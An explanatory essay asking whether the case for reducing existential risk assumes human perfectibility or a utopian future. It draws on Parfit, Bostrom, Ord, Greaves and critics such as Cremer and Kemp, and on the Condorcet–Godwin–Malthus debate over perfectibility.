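# Does the case for reducing existential risk presuppose human perfectibility and a utopian future?

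## The case for reducing existential risk, and the charge that it is utopian

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or will permanently and drastically lose its potential for a good future. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and began writing on the subject in the early 2000s. If such a risk comes true, the event is called an existential catastrophe. The usual candidates are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that acts against human interests. A small academic field now studies these dangers. In *Democratising Risk*, a critical study of the field, Cremer and Kemp (2024) put its philanthropic funding in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

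Much of the moral argument in the field comes from longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord introduced the term around 2017. Longtermists argue that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect whether they live and how well. Strong longtermism, a more demanding version that MacAskill and his colleague Hilary Greaves defended in a 2021 paper, holds that effects on the distant future often determine what people ought to do.

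Longtermists usually compare options by their expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue mission has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 people and a nine in ten chance of saving nobody. Its expected value is 100 lives, so by this measure it is better than a mission that is certain to save 50.

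### Parfit's three outcomes

The thought that extinction would be bad in a special way is older than this vocabulary. In 1982 Jonathan Schell, writing about nuclear war, described the self-destruction of the species as "a death in the cradle", a line that The New York Review of Books recalled in a 2021 review of Ord's book *The Precipice*. Two years after Schell, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the thought the form in which most philosophers now know it. On the closing pages of a long book about rationality, personal identity and future generations, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to think about three ways history might go:

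1. The world stays at peace.
2. Nuclear weapons kill 99 people out of every 100.
3. Nuclear weapons kill everybody.

Nobody disputes the order of the three outcomes, but Parfit asked which of the two gaps between them is larger. If only deaths counted, the gap between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people would be ninety-nine times as large as the gap between that war and one that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people would roughly agree, but he himself thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

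Parfit's reason was that, if humanity does not destroy itself, everything that has happened so far may be a tiny part of civilised history. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the whole of that possible history were scaled to a day, the part already lived would take up a fraction of a second. A war that kills everyone takes the lives of the remaining one per cent and also prevents the rest of that history. The argument depends on the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent recovering. If they lived on in permanent ruin, the two wars would be nearly equally bad, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers that kind of collapse as well as extinction.

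Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count the lost happiness of all the generations that never came to exist. Other people think the sum of happiness matters little and care most about the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just world community, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They would find extinction terrible because the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries.

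Someone who values the ideal goods in this way expects the future to surpass the present, so a critic can find some utopian hope in Parfit. The utilitarian argument requires only that many more people have lives worth living, and those lives could be much like today's. Parfit wrote that nobody can know how ethics will develop, and concluded only that "it is not irrational to have high hopes."

### From a comparison to a cost-benefit argument

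Parfit compared outcomes and left it open how much anyone should spend to avoid the worst of them. The EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, a reference entry on a website for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time), credits his comparison with turning many of them towards extinction risk. To get from the comparison to a priority, they add probabilities. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

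1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, its future could hold enormous value.
2. An existential catastrophe would lose all or most of that value.
3. People alive now can lower the probability of such a catastrophe, if only slightly.
4. People should rank their options by expected value.

Lowering the probability of catastrophe therefore ranks very high among the things people could do, perhaps above everything else. Let V be the expected value of the future without a catastrophe minus its expected value with one, and let Δp be the amount by which some effort lowers the probability of catastrophe. The effort's expected gain is Δp × V. If V is large enough, even a tiny Δp yields a larger expected gain than ordinary good works can.

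Bostrom's most modest calculation, in his 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumes that the Earth supports a billion people at any one time for a billion years, and that each person lives for a century. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so this makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives. A project that lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>), a change far too small for anyone to notice, would then be worth as much, in expectation, as saving 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, people.

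The calculation rests on some modest assumptions, namely that nobody leaves the Earth, that the population is about an eighth of today's, and that people live only somewhat longer on average than they do now. But it also requires that humanity last for a billion years once it has escaped the present danger, that the lives be worth living, and that a life that exists because humanity survived count for as much as the life of an existing person saved from death. These are much stronger assumptions. As Cremer and Kemp point out, many people may find the last one strange, and anyone who rejects it will get a far smaller number whatever they believe about the future.

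The third premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is uneven. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, as reported by The New York Review of Books, put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. Humans have survived some three thousand centuries of asteroids and eruptions, so the natural risk can hardly exceed one in 10,000 per century. Nearly all the rest comes from human activity: one in ten from artificial intelligence, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand from nuclear war. There is no comparable record for these dangers, and the figures are one informed person's judgement. Ord also estimates that the world spends less than 0.001 per cent of its total product on protecting itself from technological self-destruction. If he is even roughly right, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point seems a modest hope, though nobody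 can measure a change that small.

Some critics object to ranking by expected value for reasons that don't depend on what the future looks like. The reviewer of *The Precipice* worried that anyone who weighs the whole future at full value will become a moral slave to it. The safer people make the future, the longer they can expect it to last, and the more reason they have to sacrifice for the next small gain in safety. This objection is separate from the charge of utopianism, since it would stand even if the coming centuries were drab.

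### "Astronomical Waste"

A decade before the frugal calculation, Bostrom (2003) had started from the largest future he could defend. In *Astronomical Waste*, he observed that stars are burning throughout the universe while nobody uses their energy, and asked what is lost by leaving it unused. He based his estimates on the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Even on his most cautious estimate, which assumes ordinary biological humans living around its stars, each second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives.

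Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who accepts this should put safety far ahead of speed, although it seems to be a reason to put faster technological progress ahead of almost everything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. Losing ten million years out of a billion means losing one per cent of the total, which is the same expected loss as a one per cent chance of losing everything. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For a standard utilitarian, the instruction to maximise expected utility therefore reduces to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

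Bostrom acknowledged that his argument assumes future lives would be worthwhile. He called this a weak assumption, because people commonly suppose that most present lives are worthwhile and because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably secure at least minimally good living conditions. The argument is compatible with non-utilitarian accounts of what makes a life go well, such as those that value flourishing, friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that value adds up across people and does not shrink merely because it comes later. Bostrom said both conditions could be loosened somewhat without changing the conclusion.

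The result changes for people who hold a person-affecting view, on which we have duties mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so the absence of possible people is no loss. For them, Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives then in progress. He placed this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and called it a very important concern but not a dominating one. But he added that medical advances might allow some people now alive to survive long enough to enjoy the resources of the galaxies themselves, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about one per cent. A person-affecting utilitarian who agreed would have to balance safety against speed, since people now alive would need the new technology before they died of old age.

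This last passage contains the most extravagant sentence in the paper, about living "for perhaps billions of subjective years with greatly expanded capacities". In context, it describes an unlikely outcome and supports a side argument for people who reject the main one. The main argument requires only lives that are worth living, though it requires a great many of them, spread across a supercluster. Readers who come to the subject through "Astronomical Waste" may understandably, but mistakenly, think the whole case is about settling space and transforming human life.

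### The objection in four claims

Critics have said as much, in several versions and with different targets. The charge of utopianism has no single author. In its full form it contains four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. The argument assumes that humanity will solve its problems, including the conflicts and follies that now put it in danger.
2. The argument assumes that humanity will spread through space.
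3. The argument assumes that the resulting life will be very good.
4. To believe all this is unscientific, and unworthy of people who pride themselves on following evidence.

Cremer and Kemp come nearest to stating the first three together. They write that a calculation favouring the reduction of existential risk over saving millions of people today often relies on continued technological development, happy future people and interstellar settlements. They call the outlook behind it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (the more well-being in total, the better) and transhumanism (there is value in moving beyond present human biology). This describes how defenders commonly argue, but it does not show that they must argue that way, since Bostrom's frugal calculation contains no interstellar settlements. Cremer and Kemp also object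 that few people share these three beliefs and that it is undemocratic to build the study of everyone's survival on them, an objection that would stand even if the charge of utopianism were fully answered.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy, the philosopher Alice Crary describes longtermists as people who think humanity will either destroy itself or "realise a glorious future", and who want it to outlast the Earth by colonising planets around other stars. She accepts the common journalistic charge that longtermism indulges the "techno-utopian fantasies" of its rich donors, but thinks it misses the main fault, an abstract, calculating method that hides injustice from the people who use it. Her objection would therefore still apply to a longtermist who gave up all hope of space travel.

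Reviewers in the general press have been blunter. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, The New Republic's review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, finds a "blend of wild-eyed techno-optimism and utopianism" and complains that MacAskill ignores the physical limits on economic growth. This is a version of the claim about solving problems, in which the problems that technology will not solve are scarce minerals and a damaged biosphere. An article in the New Statesman turns the claim about space into one about duty, saying that longtermism implies "a moral duty of sorts to colonise space". This accusation differs from the one in the list, because a person can think that humanity ought to settle the galaxy and also that it probably never will.

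Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, is the critic to consult on the claim about science. Torres (2022), in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, presents longtermism as a secular religion and the work of "so-called rationalists". The philosopher Read, in *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed 'long-termism'*, follows Torres and calls the belief in a post-human or spacefaring destiny a credo.

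Defenders have answered that such critics treat one group's vision as the whole position. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case but concedes that some early and well-known longtermists did focus too much on technological utopias. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk magazine on Torres's habit of grouping movements such as effective altruism and transhumanism under one acronym, argues that people who hold one of these beliefs often reject the others. For example, an effective altruist may fear advanced artificial intelligence and have no interest in transhumanism.

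Still, defenders have sometimes left themselves open to the charge. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an introduction by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends making survival civilisation's first priority because it preserves "the chance to solve all our other problems". A sceptic about human nature could accept this, since it doesn't predict that we will solve them. But the same sentence goes on to mention "a far better future", which a reader could easily take as a promise.

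## What perfectibility, progress and utopia mean

"A far better future" could mean one in which fewer children die of malaria, or one in which nobody dies at all. People who call the case for reducing existential risk utopian seldom say which of these they find implausible. Their vocabulary, especially "perfectibility", goes back to a dispute of the 1790s, and the writers in that dispute were often more precise than later ones.

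### Improvement without a fixed limit

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet set out to show that nature has put no limit on the improvement of human faculties. His *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published posthumously in 1795, divides history into nine epochs and adds a tenth for the future. How strong his claim sounds depends partly on the translation. Human perfectibility is "absolutely infinite" in the English version of 1802, *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, and "truly indefinite" in the version of 1955, *Progress of the Human Mind*. Keith Baker, who translated the tenth epoch in 2004, mostly replaced "perfectibility" with terms like "betterment", because the word suggests absolute perfection more strongly in today's English than it did in eighteenth-century French.

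Even in the mildest translation, Condorcet says that progress may speed up or slow down but can never go backwards as long as the earth keeps its place in the universe and no general cataclysm robs humanity of its faculties and resources. He knew that it had gone backwards before. His *Sketch* devotes the whole sixth epoch to the decline of learning in the early Middle Ages, but he adds that the light of reason later returned to the West, "never again to be extinguished". He is more careful when he predicts progress than when he guarantees it, and asks only that a philosopher give his conjectures as much certainty as past observations support.

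If Condorcet is right that no human power can reverse progress, there is little reason to fear that nuclear war or engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe. The remaining threats would be natural ones, such as comets. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century, nearly all of it from human activity, contradicts Condorcet's claim.

The English philosophical anarchist William Godwin defined "perfectible" as able to become continually better in the revised text of his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (first published in 1793). He said that the word does not mean able to reach perfection, and even that it rules perfection out, since anyone who reached perfection would have to stop improving. He also thought nobody would reach it, because minds start in complete ignorance and learn from one impression after another, so knowledge keeps growing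 for as long as people perceive and remember.

He arrived at perfectibility through a theory of action:

1. People's voluntary actions follow their opinions.
2. Sound reasoning beats error whenever someone has explained it properly, and a patient enough teacher can explain it to anyone.
3. Vice and moral weakness rest on ignorance and error.
4. Truth can therefore drive them out, and human beings can go on improving.

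Godwin thought that people can attain every excellence they can conceive, unless the structure of their bodies plainly forbids it. This is a stronger claim than his definition of perfectibility.

Yet Godwin didn't think that truth's victory was assured. He recalled some English controversies over the Trinity and Christian revelation in which the innovators had not clearly lost the argument, but which were almost forgotten fifty years later. For truth to win, he thought, its books or disciples must survive, no new Attila must overrun the civilised world, and "no comet must come in the meantime and sweep away the human species". A 1978 article, which libertarianism.org summarises in *Godwin: Flux vs. Stasis*, likewise calls it an oversimplification to say that Godwin believed in a necessary march towards perfection. He anticipated the study of existential risk by recognising that humanity could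 be capable of endless improvement and still go extinct.

### Malthus and the ceiling

Thomas Malthus argued against both Condorcet and Godwin in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). His best-known argument, which he called the principal one against perfectibility, is that population outgrows the food supply if nothing checks it. He concluded that a society that made everybody equal and comfortable would soon have too many people to feed and fall back into want. Condorcet had foreseen this difficulty in the tenth epoch, which a modern sourcebook excerpts as *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*. He thought it was very far off and expected people to have learned to limit their numbers by then. Godwin thought it was myriads of centuries away, but Malthus replied that it was "not thirty years, or even thirty days" away.

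So far the evidence favors Condorcet over Malthus. World population has grown about eightfold since 1798, people eat better and live longer on average, and in most rich countries they choose to have few children. But two centuries is a short time to test a claim about limits, and Malthus could still be right that a limit exists even if he was wrong about when we would reach it.

Condorcet also says that people's obligations to those who do not yet exist "do not consist in giving life, but in giving happiness", and he mocks the idea of filling the earth with useless and unhappy beings. Bostrom, in his calculation of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, counts a life that exists because humanity survived as equal to a life saved. Condorcet believed in unlimited human improvement but would apparently have refused to count that way, so belief in perfectibility doesn't by itself lead to the conclusion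 that extinction is astronomically bad.

Malthus's second argument, about logic, has held up better than his argument about food. Condorcet inferred that the human life span could grow without end because nobody can say exactly where its growth must stop. Malthus replied that a limit can exist even if nobody can locate it. Breeders in Leicestershire were producing sheep with ever smaller heads and legs, and although nobody could name the smallest size these would reach, anyone could say with confidence that they would never be as small as a rat's. Similarly, a gardener can't describe the finest possible carnation, but he knows that it will not grow as large as a cabbage.

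The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on rises forever but never reaches 1. Something that improves in this way is perfectible by Godwin's definition, even though it has a ceiling. Condorcet's claim about the life span, as Malthus reports it, allows for something stronger, an increase beyond any limit. The sheep example is evidence against unlimited increase, but not against endless improvement below a ceiling.

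Malthus used a different argument against Godwin's version, based on human appetites. A drinker may understand that drink is ruining him and drink anyway. Malthus compares hunger, lust and the love of liquor to the sun's pull on the moon. He argues that a philosopher who treats people as purely rational will get their conduct wrong, just as an astronomer who leaves out the sun's pull will get the moon's path wrong. If this is right, Godwin's fourth step can fail even if his second succeeds completely. But Malthus did not oppose improvement as such. He granted that selective breeding could improve human beings to a degree, and in the heading of a later chapter he promised to illustrate "the real perfectibility of man".

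In the modern argument, Bostrom's conservative calculation does not require population or lifespan to keep rising. The result would be the same if Malthus's ceiling were at today's level, as long as life under that ceiling is worth living.

### Perfect at what?

Godwin and Condorcet were talking about improvement, but earlier thinkers meant actual perfection, which they understood in several ways. The philosopher John Passmore lists eight in his history of the idea, *The Perfectibility of Man* (1970). Several are religious, such as complete obedience to God's will or becoming godlike. Two of the eight are relevant here.

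The first is perfection in a task, which Passmore calls technical perfection. An accountant, for example, can draw up perfect balance sheets. In a late work of 1831, Godwin argued that every normally endowed person has talents suited to some task, and so can produce something perfect of its kind. Passmore sees two obstacles to concluding from this that human beings as such are perfectible. A perfect accountant may be a dreadful public speaker, and a person can perfect himself as a torturer or a blackmailer. Plato avoided both obstacles by giving each citizen a single respectable job in an ideal city, but then the city's perfection must have a source other than skill.

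The second sense is freedom from moral flaw, which Passmore calls immaculate perfection. To apply it, people first have to agree on what counts as a flaw, and Passmore thinks moralists have often changed their minds about human perfectibility only because they had changed their ideal. Endless improvement, Godwin's sense in *Political Justice*, is not among the eight senses, which suggests how far Godwin had moved from the tradition that gave him the word.

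Preventing a catastrophe requires some of the first kind of excellence but none of the second. Astronomers have to find dangerous asteroids, and laboratory staff have to contain dangerous viruses. They have to do this well enough, but not perfectly, and they can do it even if they are vain, greedy and quarrelsome. People write safety rules and arms treaties because they expect one another to be flawed.

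### Five claims in three strengths

Perfectibility is distinct from four related ideas. Progress, as used here, means that things have got better. Meliorism, from the Latin for "better", is the view that people can make things better through effort. A utopia is an ideal or nearly ideal society. Transhumanist change means that people turn into a different kind of being, with capacities that no present human has. Each can be claimed as possible, probable or certain.

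| Claim | Possible | Probable | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Life may have got better over the centuries | It probably has | It undoubtedly has |
| Meliorism | Effort can make life better | Effort will probably make life better | Effort is bound to make life better |
| Perfectibility (endless improvement) | Nothing known rules out improvement without end | Improvement will probably continue as long as people do | Nothing short of a cosmic accident can stop it |
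| Utopia | A nearly ideal society could arise | One probably will | One is sure to |
| Transhumanist change | People could become a different kind of being | They probably will | They inevitably will |

Each form implies the weaker forms to its left but none of those to its right. The rows are also more independent than they look. A meliorist can think the last thousand years were a disaster, and someone who accepts that life has improved can suspect that the improvement is over. Godwin's perfectibility even conflicts with utopia if utopia is a finished state, because he would be wrong if a society had nothing left to improve. People could also become another kind of being and be worse off for it.

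Condorcet's introduction belongs in the last column of the third row. Modern writers have made equally strong claims about the fifth row. A co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' review of *Eclipse of Man*, predicts that the biological causes of suffering will be gone entirely within about a thousand years. Critics have a fair case for calling such claims prophecies. But many defenders of existential risk reduction would put utopia in the first column, and many of their critics could agree.

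### Three futures

These distinctions are easier to judge when applied to three possible futures. In the first, a world much like today's lasts a million years. In the second, the world slowly improves, with wars and dark ages along the way. The third is the world of Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), in which an imaginary posthuman, a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, writes to someone alive now. The posthuman has enjoyed a very long life, an enlarged mind and a happiness that human words can't describe, and urges the reader to seek the same. None of the three older authors considered these futures, so what follows is inference from what they wrote.

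Godwin would find the first world dismal rather than utopian, and probably impossible, since on his theory knowledge accumulates for as long as people can remember anything. Malthus would recognise its inhabitants, whose appetites are unchanged, but their comfort might surprise him. Today's world includes billions of well-fed people, and he would have expected population growth to use up the surplus within a generation. A critic of utopia, who distrusts all talk of nearly ideal societies, would find nothing ideal in a world that still has slums and wars. Yet such a critic might share the worry of The New Republic's reviewer about finite minerals and a damaged biosphere, and doubt that anything like our present economy could last a million years, as even this least ambitious of the three futures assumes.

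The second world is close to the one Godwin expected if the comet missed the Earth, though he hoped for faster progress. Malthus could readily accept the setbacks, and he would object to the improvement only if someone claimed it had no limit. Most critics of utopia could accept this world too. Karl Popper, the best known of them, attacked plans to rebuild whole societies from a blueprint and recommended reform one step at a time.

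These thinkers would disagree about whether the third of these worlds is utopian. Malthus would certainly say it is. He wrote that analogy with the past suggests people will discover more laws of nature, but that nothing suggests they will acquire a sixth sense or "a new species of power in the human mind". He also thought Godwin's and Condorcet's conjectures about very long life showed a longing for immortality in men who had given up religion. Torres made a similar accusation against longtermists more than two centuries later.

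It is harder to say whether Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" describes perfectibility in Godwin's sense. Godwin conjectured that the human life span might grow indefinitely, but his definition of perfectibility excludes whatever the human frame plainly rules out, and Bostrom's posthuman has replaced that frame. The letter fits Condorcet's view more easily, because he asked whether our natural faculties themselves might improve and hoped that they would. The letter is openly utopian, as its title shows, but its writer claims to be only one of the reader's possible futures, so a critic who attacks it as a forecast misreads it.

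Bostrom's conservative calculation describes the first world, but with fewer people and a thousand times the duration. The future he hopes for in the letter is closer to the third. The calculation does not depend on the letter, though a critic can fairly point out that he holds both views.

### Rubin's objection to endless improvement

Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, thinks the hope for progress is itself dangerous. His book *Eclipse of Man* follows the idea of progress from Condorcet to present-day transhumanists and argues that it ends in the disappearance of the humans it was meant to help. Its publisher, Encounter Books, calls the rush towards a posthuman future "an ideology of human extinction".

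The Claremont Review of Books quotes and reports Rubin's argument that transhumanists promise the public more of the health, intelligence and long life people already want, but that their own assumptions commit them to changes with no stopping point, towards beings whom nobody alive today could understand. The promise therefore fails on its own terms, because "people like us are not going to be around to enjoy it". Rubin adds that people can judge whether a change is an improvement only because human experience has stayed recognisable over time. Thousands of years ago, people already grew food and had disobedient children. Without that continuity, nobody would have a standard by which to call the result progress.

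If Rubin is right, the third future is a way for humanity to end, and someone who values humanity as it is should want protection from it as much as from an asteroid. Rubin accuses transhumanists of valuing human beings too little, while the critics in the last section accused longtermists of expecting too much of them. His argument gives no reason to reject the first future, though, and little reason to reject the second, in which people remain human.

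The Claremont reviewer, who admires the book, doubts the part about standards. He argues that truth, beauty and virtue would still be good for our successors, and that few people could reasonably object to better health or greater intelligence used to pursue them. If the change came slowly, it might resemble one generation succeeding another in the ordinary way. Some things, such as real houses on real beaches, would still be scarce, and our successors would still need politics to share them out.

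Transhumanists have an answer to the charge of replacement, which Bostrom put in the title of another 2008 essay, "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". A child who becomes an adult gains abilities and pleasures that the child could not have imagined, and nobody says that the adult has killed and replaced the child. Bostrom argued that a person could also survive a much larger change if it came gradually, if the person freely chose each step, and if memories and many basic desires carried over. This is a good reply for someone who lives through the whole change. It is weaker for humanity as a whole, because most people would die of old age along the way, and their remote descendants might remember nothing of them and share none of their desires.

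## Whether an ideal future is part of the definition of existential risk

Rubin counts the replacement of human beings by posthumans as one of the ways humanity could end. Bostrom, in the paper that introduced existential risk as a technical term, listed nearly the opposite as a disaster, in which human beings survive but can never become posthuman. If the term's definition includes that outcome, anyone who sets out to reduce existential risk presupposes an ideal future.

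### Bostrom's two definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He derived this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning its victims either die or permanently lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, a life sentence in prison is terminal in this sense. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

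The standard so far is the victims' own aspirations, with no mention of an ideal society. Bostrom introduces an ideal when he classifies existential risks into four types, all but the first of which depend on the idea of posthumanity. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into a posthuman society. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

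Bostrom reworded the definition in his 2013 article. An existential risk now threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction" or with the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" allows for the fact that everything ends eventually, and "desirable" concedes that some of the things intelligent life could do aren't worth protecting. He also replaced posthumanity as the dividing line with technological maturity, the condition of having nearly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is possible. His four types of existential catastrophe became:

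1. **Extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. It may collapse and fail to recover, collapse again and again, or simply level off.
3. **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is bad beyond repair, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow.
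4. **Later ruin.** Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, but loses them before it has made full use of them.

Technological maturity is a less demanding ideal than posthumanity, because it concerns what a civilisation can do and leaves open what its members are like and how they use their powers. But Bostrom still held the older ideal. As Cremer and Kemp report, he wrote in the same article that permanently closing off any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

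Bostrom counts levelling off as a catastrophe because of what humanity would forgo, even though it need not make anyone suffer or die early. His larger estimates of the number of future lives depend on people using advanced technology to settle other stars, and the 10<sup>16</sup> lives he calculates for a future on Earth are a tiny fraction of those estimates. By that measure, a civilisation that stays at a modest level of technology forever loses nearly all the future lives it could have had, even if all its members are content.

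The future described in the same article's Earth-bound calculation would itself count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, unless its billion people reached technological maturity at some point. Bostrom's argument for preventing extinction therefore doesn't depend on an ideal future, although his classification of catastrophes does.

### The sustainable billion-year society

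Cremer and Kemp use a very similar test case, in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. They point out that Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they think many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent.

The definition covers both the billion-year society and the nuclear war without treating them as equally bad, just as a law against theft covers both shoplifting and bank robbery. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the society could contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives that the war would prevent. But the category affects priorities. Bostrom listed familiar disasters, including both world wars and the Black Death, and called even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he contrasted efficient philanthropy with "feel-good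 projects of suboptimal efficacy". Someone who used the classification to guide spending could put avoiding a technological plateau ahead of preventing a war that killed hundreds of millions of people and left the rest to rebuild.

Cremer and Kemp trace the verdict on the billion-year society to the three pillars of the techno-utopian approach. A transhumanist will think this society lacks the best kinds of life. A total utilitarian, who treats people as what Cremer and Kemp call "containers" of value, will think it also lacks most of the people who could have existed. A strong longtermist will see these losses as a reason to act now. In the version of strong longtermism Cremer and Kemp attack, we have an overwhelming duty to secure the larger future, by exceptional measures if necessary.

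Total utilitarianism seems to matter most here. A total utilitarian with no interest in posthumans would still regret that all the ordinary people who could have lived around other stars never existed. Someone who rejects all three beliefs and cares mainly about virtue or equality could regard the billion-year society as a triumph.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that some publications in this tradition don't explicitly support every part of the approach, though they think the most widely read ones share much of it. They describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model like "capitalism", which people use even though capitalist countries differ. This makes their critique hard to refute, since a longtermist who rejects transhumanism doesn't count as a counterexample. But they reasonably add that their criticisms apply to a publication only to the extent that it relies on the belief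 in question.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are rare is weaker than their confidence suggests. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and fewer still are total utilitarians. But a survey of philosophers doesn't measure what the public believes, and nearly a quarter is a substantial share in a profession that Cremer and Kemp describe as having no consensus.

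For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men, with a median age in the early thirties. The survey shows who joined the association but not how many other people would agree with its members, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows. They give no figure for strong longtermism, and the few surveys they cite on the value of adding future people found that answers depend on context and wording. Still, it is reasonable to guess that few people hold all three beliefs.

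Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry about relying on a single unusual view when the UN Secretary-General and the British government are listening to the people who hold it.

### Potential as what remains open

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", without mentioning technological maturity. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He names extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia with little or no value, but not a future in which humanity lives comfortably and stops advancing.

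Defined this way, potential is what remains possible, so no one has to predict what will happen. A government that confiscates a woman's passport takes away her option to travel abroad, even if she would never have used it. Similarly, a pessimist can believe that extinction would destroy humanity's potential and still expect humanity to waste that potential if it survives. The billion-year society also keeps its potential under this definition, provided that each generation could still choose to live differently.

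But the set of possible futures must be narrowed before it can explain why extinction is bad. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari points out that these futures include genocides and ages of mass suffering. If extinction is bad because it closes off possible futures, then it is bad partly because it prevents futures like these, which is an odd thing to believe. She suggests counting only the good futures, however one understands "good". This solves the problem, but it means "potential" is no longer a neutral term.

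Maheshwari is also unsure whether humanity has a goal it could fail to reach. Ord compares human extinction to the death of a young person. The philosopher James Lenman doubts such comparisons because this is humanity's childhood if it lasts another million years, but its old age if it ends tomorrow. Maheshwari asks how anyone could establish that humanity has fulfilled its potential, or that it hasn't already done so. She thinks the case for protecting the future can begin without the comparison, and she seems to be right. Parfit's argument about the two nuclear wars assumes that human history could be long, but not that it has a goal.

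Defining potential as the best future that is still possible raises a further difficulty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a one per cent chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humans die out. The best future is still possible, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential, even though the takeover is the kind of event that the concept of existential catastrophe is supposed to cover.

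Greaves also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Ord discusses this version in a note, and it comes closest to making human perfectibility part of the definition. Greaves rejects it because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes only because nobody expects humanity to act so well. If we assume ideal conduct, a permanent dictatorship no longer counts as a catastrophe. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value.

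### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a similar definition, calling an existential catastrophe "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". On this definition, the rise of a dictatorship that people have only a slight chance of escaping is an existential catastrophe. If they later lose that chance, that is a second catastrophe. If they do escape, that is an "existential eucatastrophe", a large gain in expected value.

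Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares our situation with "the most optimistic potential we could reach", so that failing to achieve something wonderful is itself a catastrophe. Their own definition compares prospects after an event with prospects before it. Greaves makes the comparison more exact. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E<sub>c</sub> its expected value if the event happens, and E<sub>x</sub> its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

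E − E<sub>c</sub> > α(E − E<sub>x</sub>),

where α is a large fraction such as 0.5 or 0.9. With α at 0.9, an event qualifies if it destroys more than nine tenths of the value that extinction would destroy. Greaves would add that the loss must be permanent. Her yardstick is extinction rather than utopia, and it works only if early extinction would be enormously bad, which she says openly that she is assuming.

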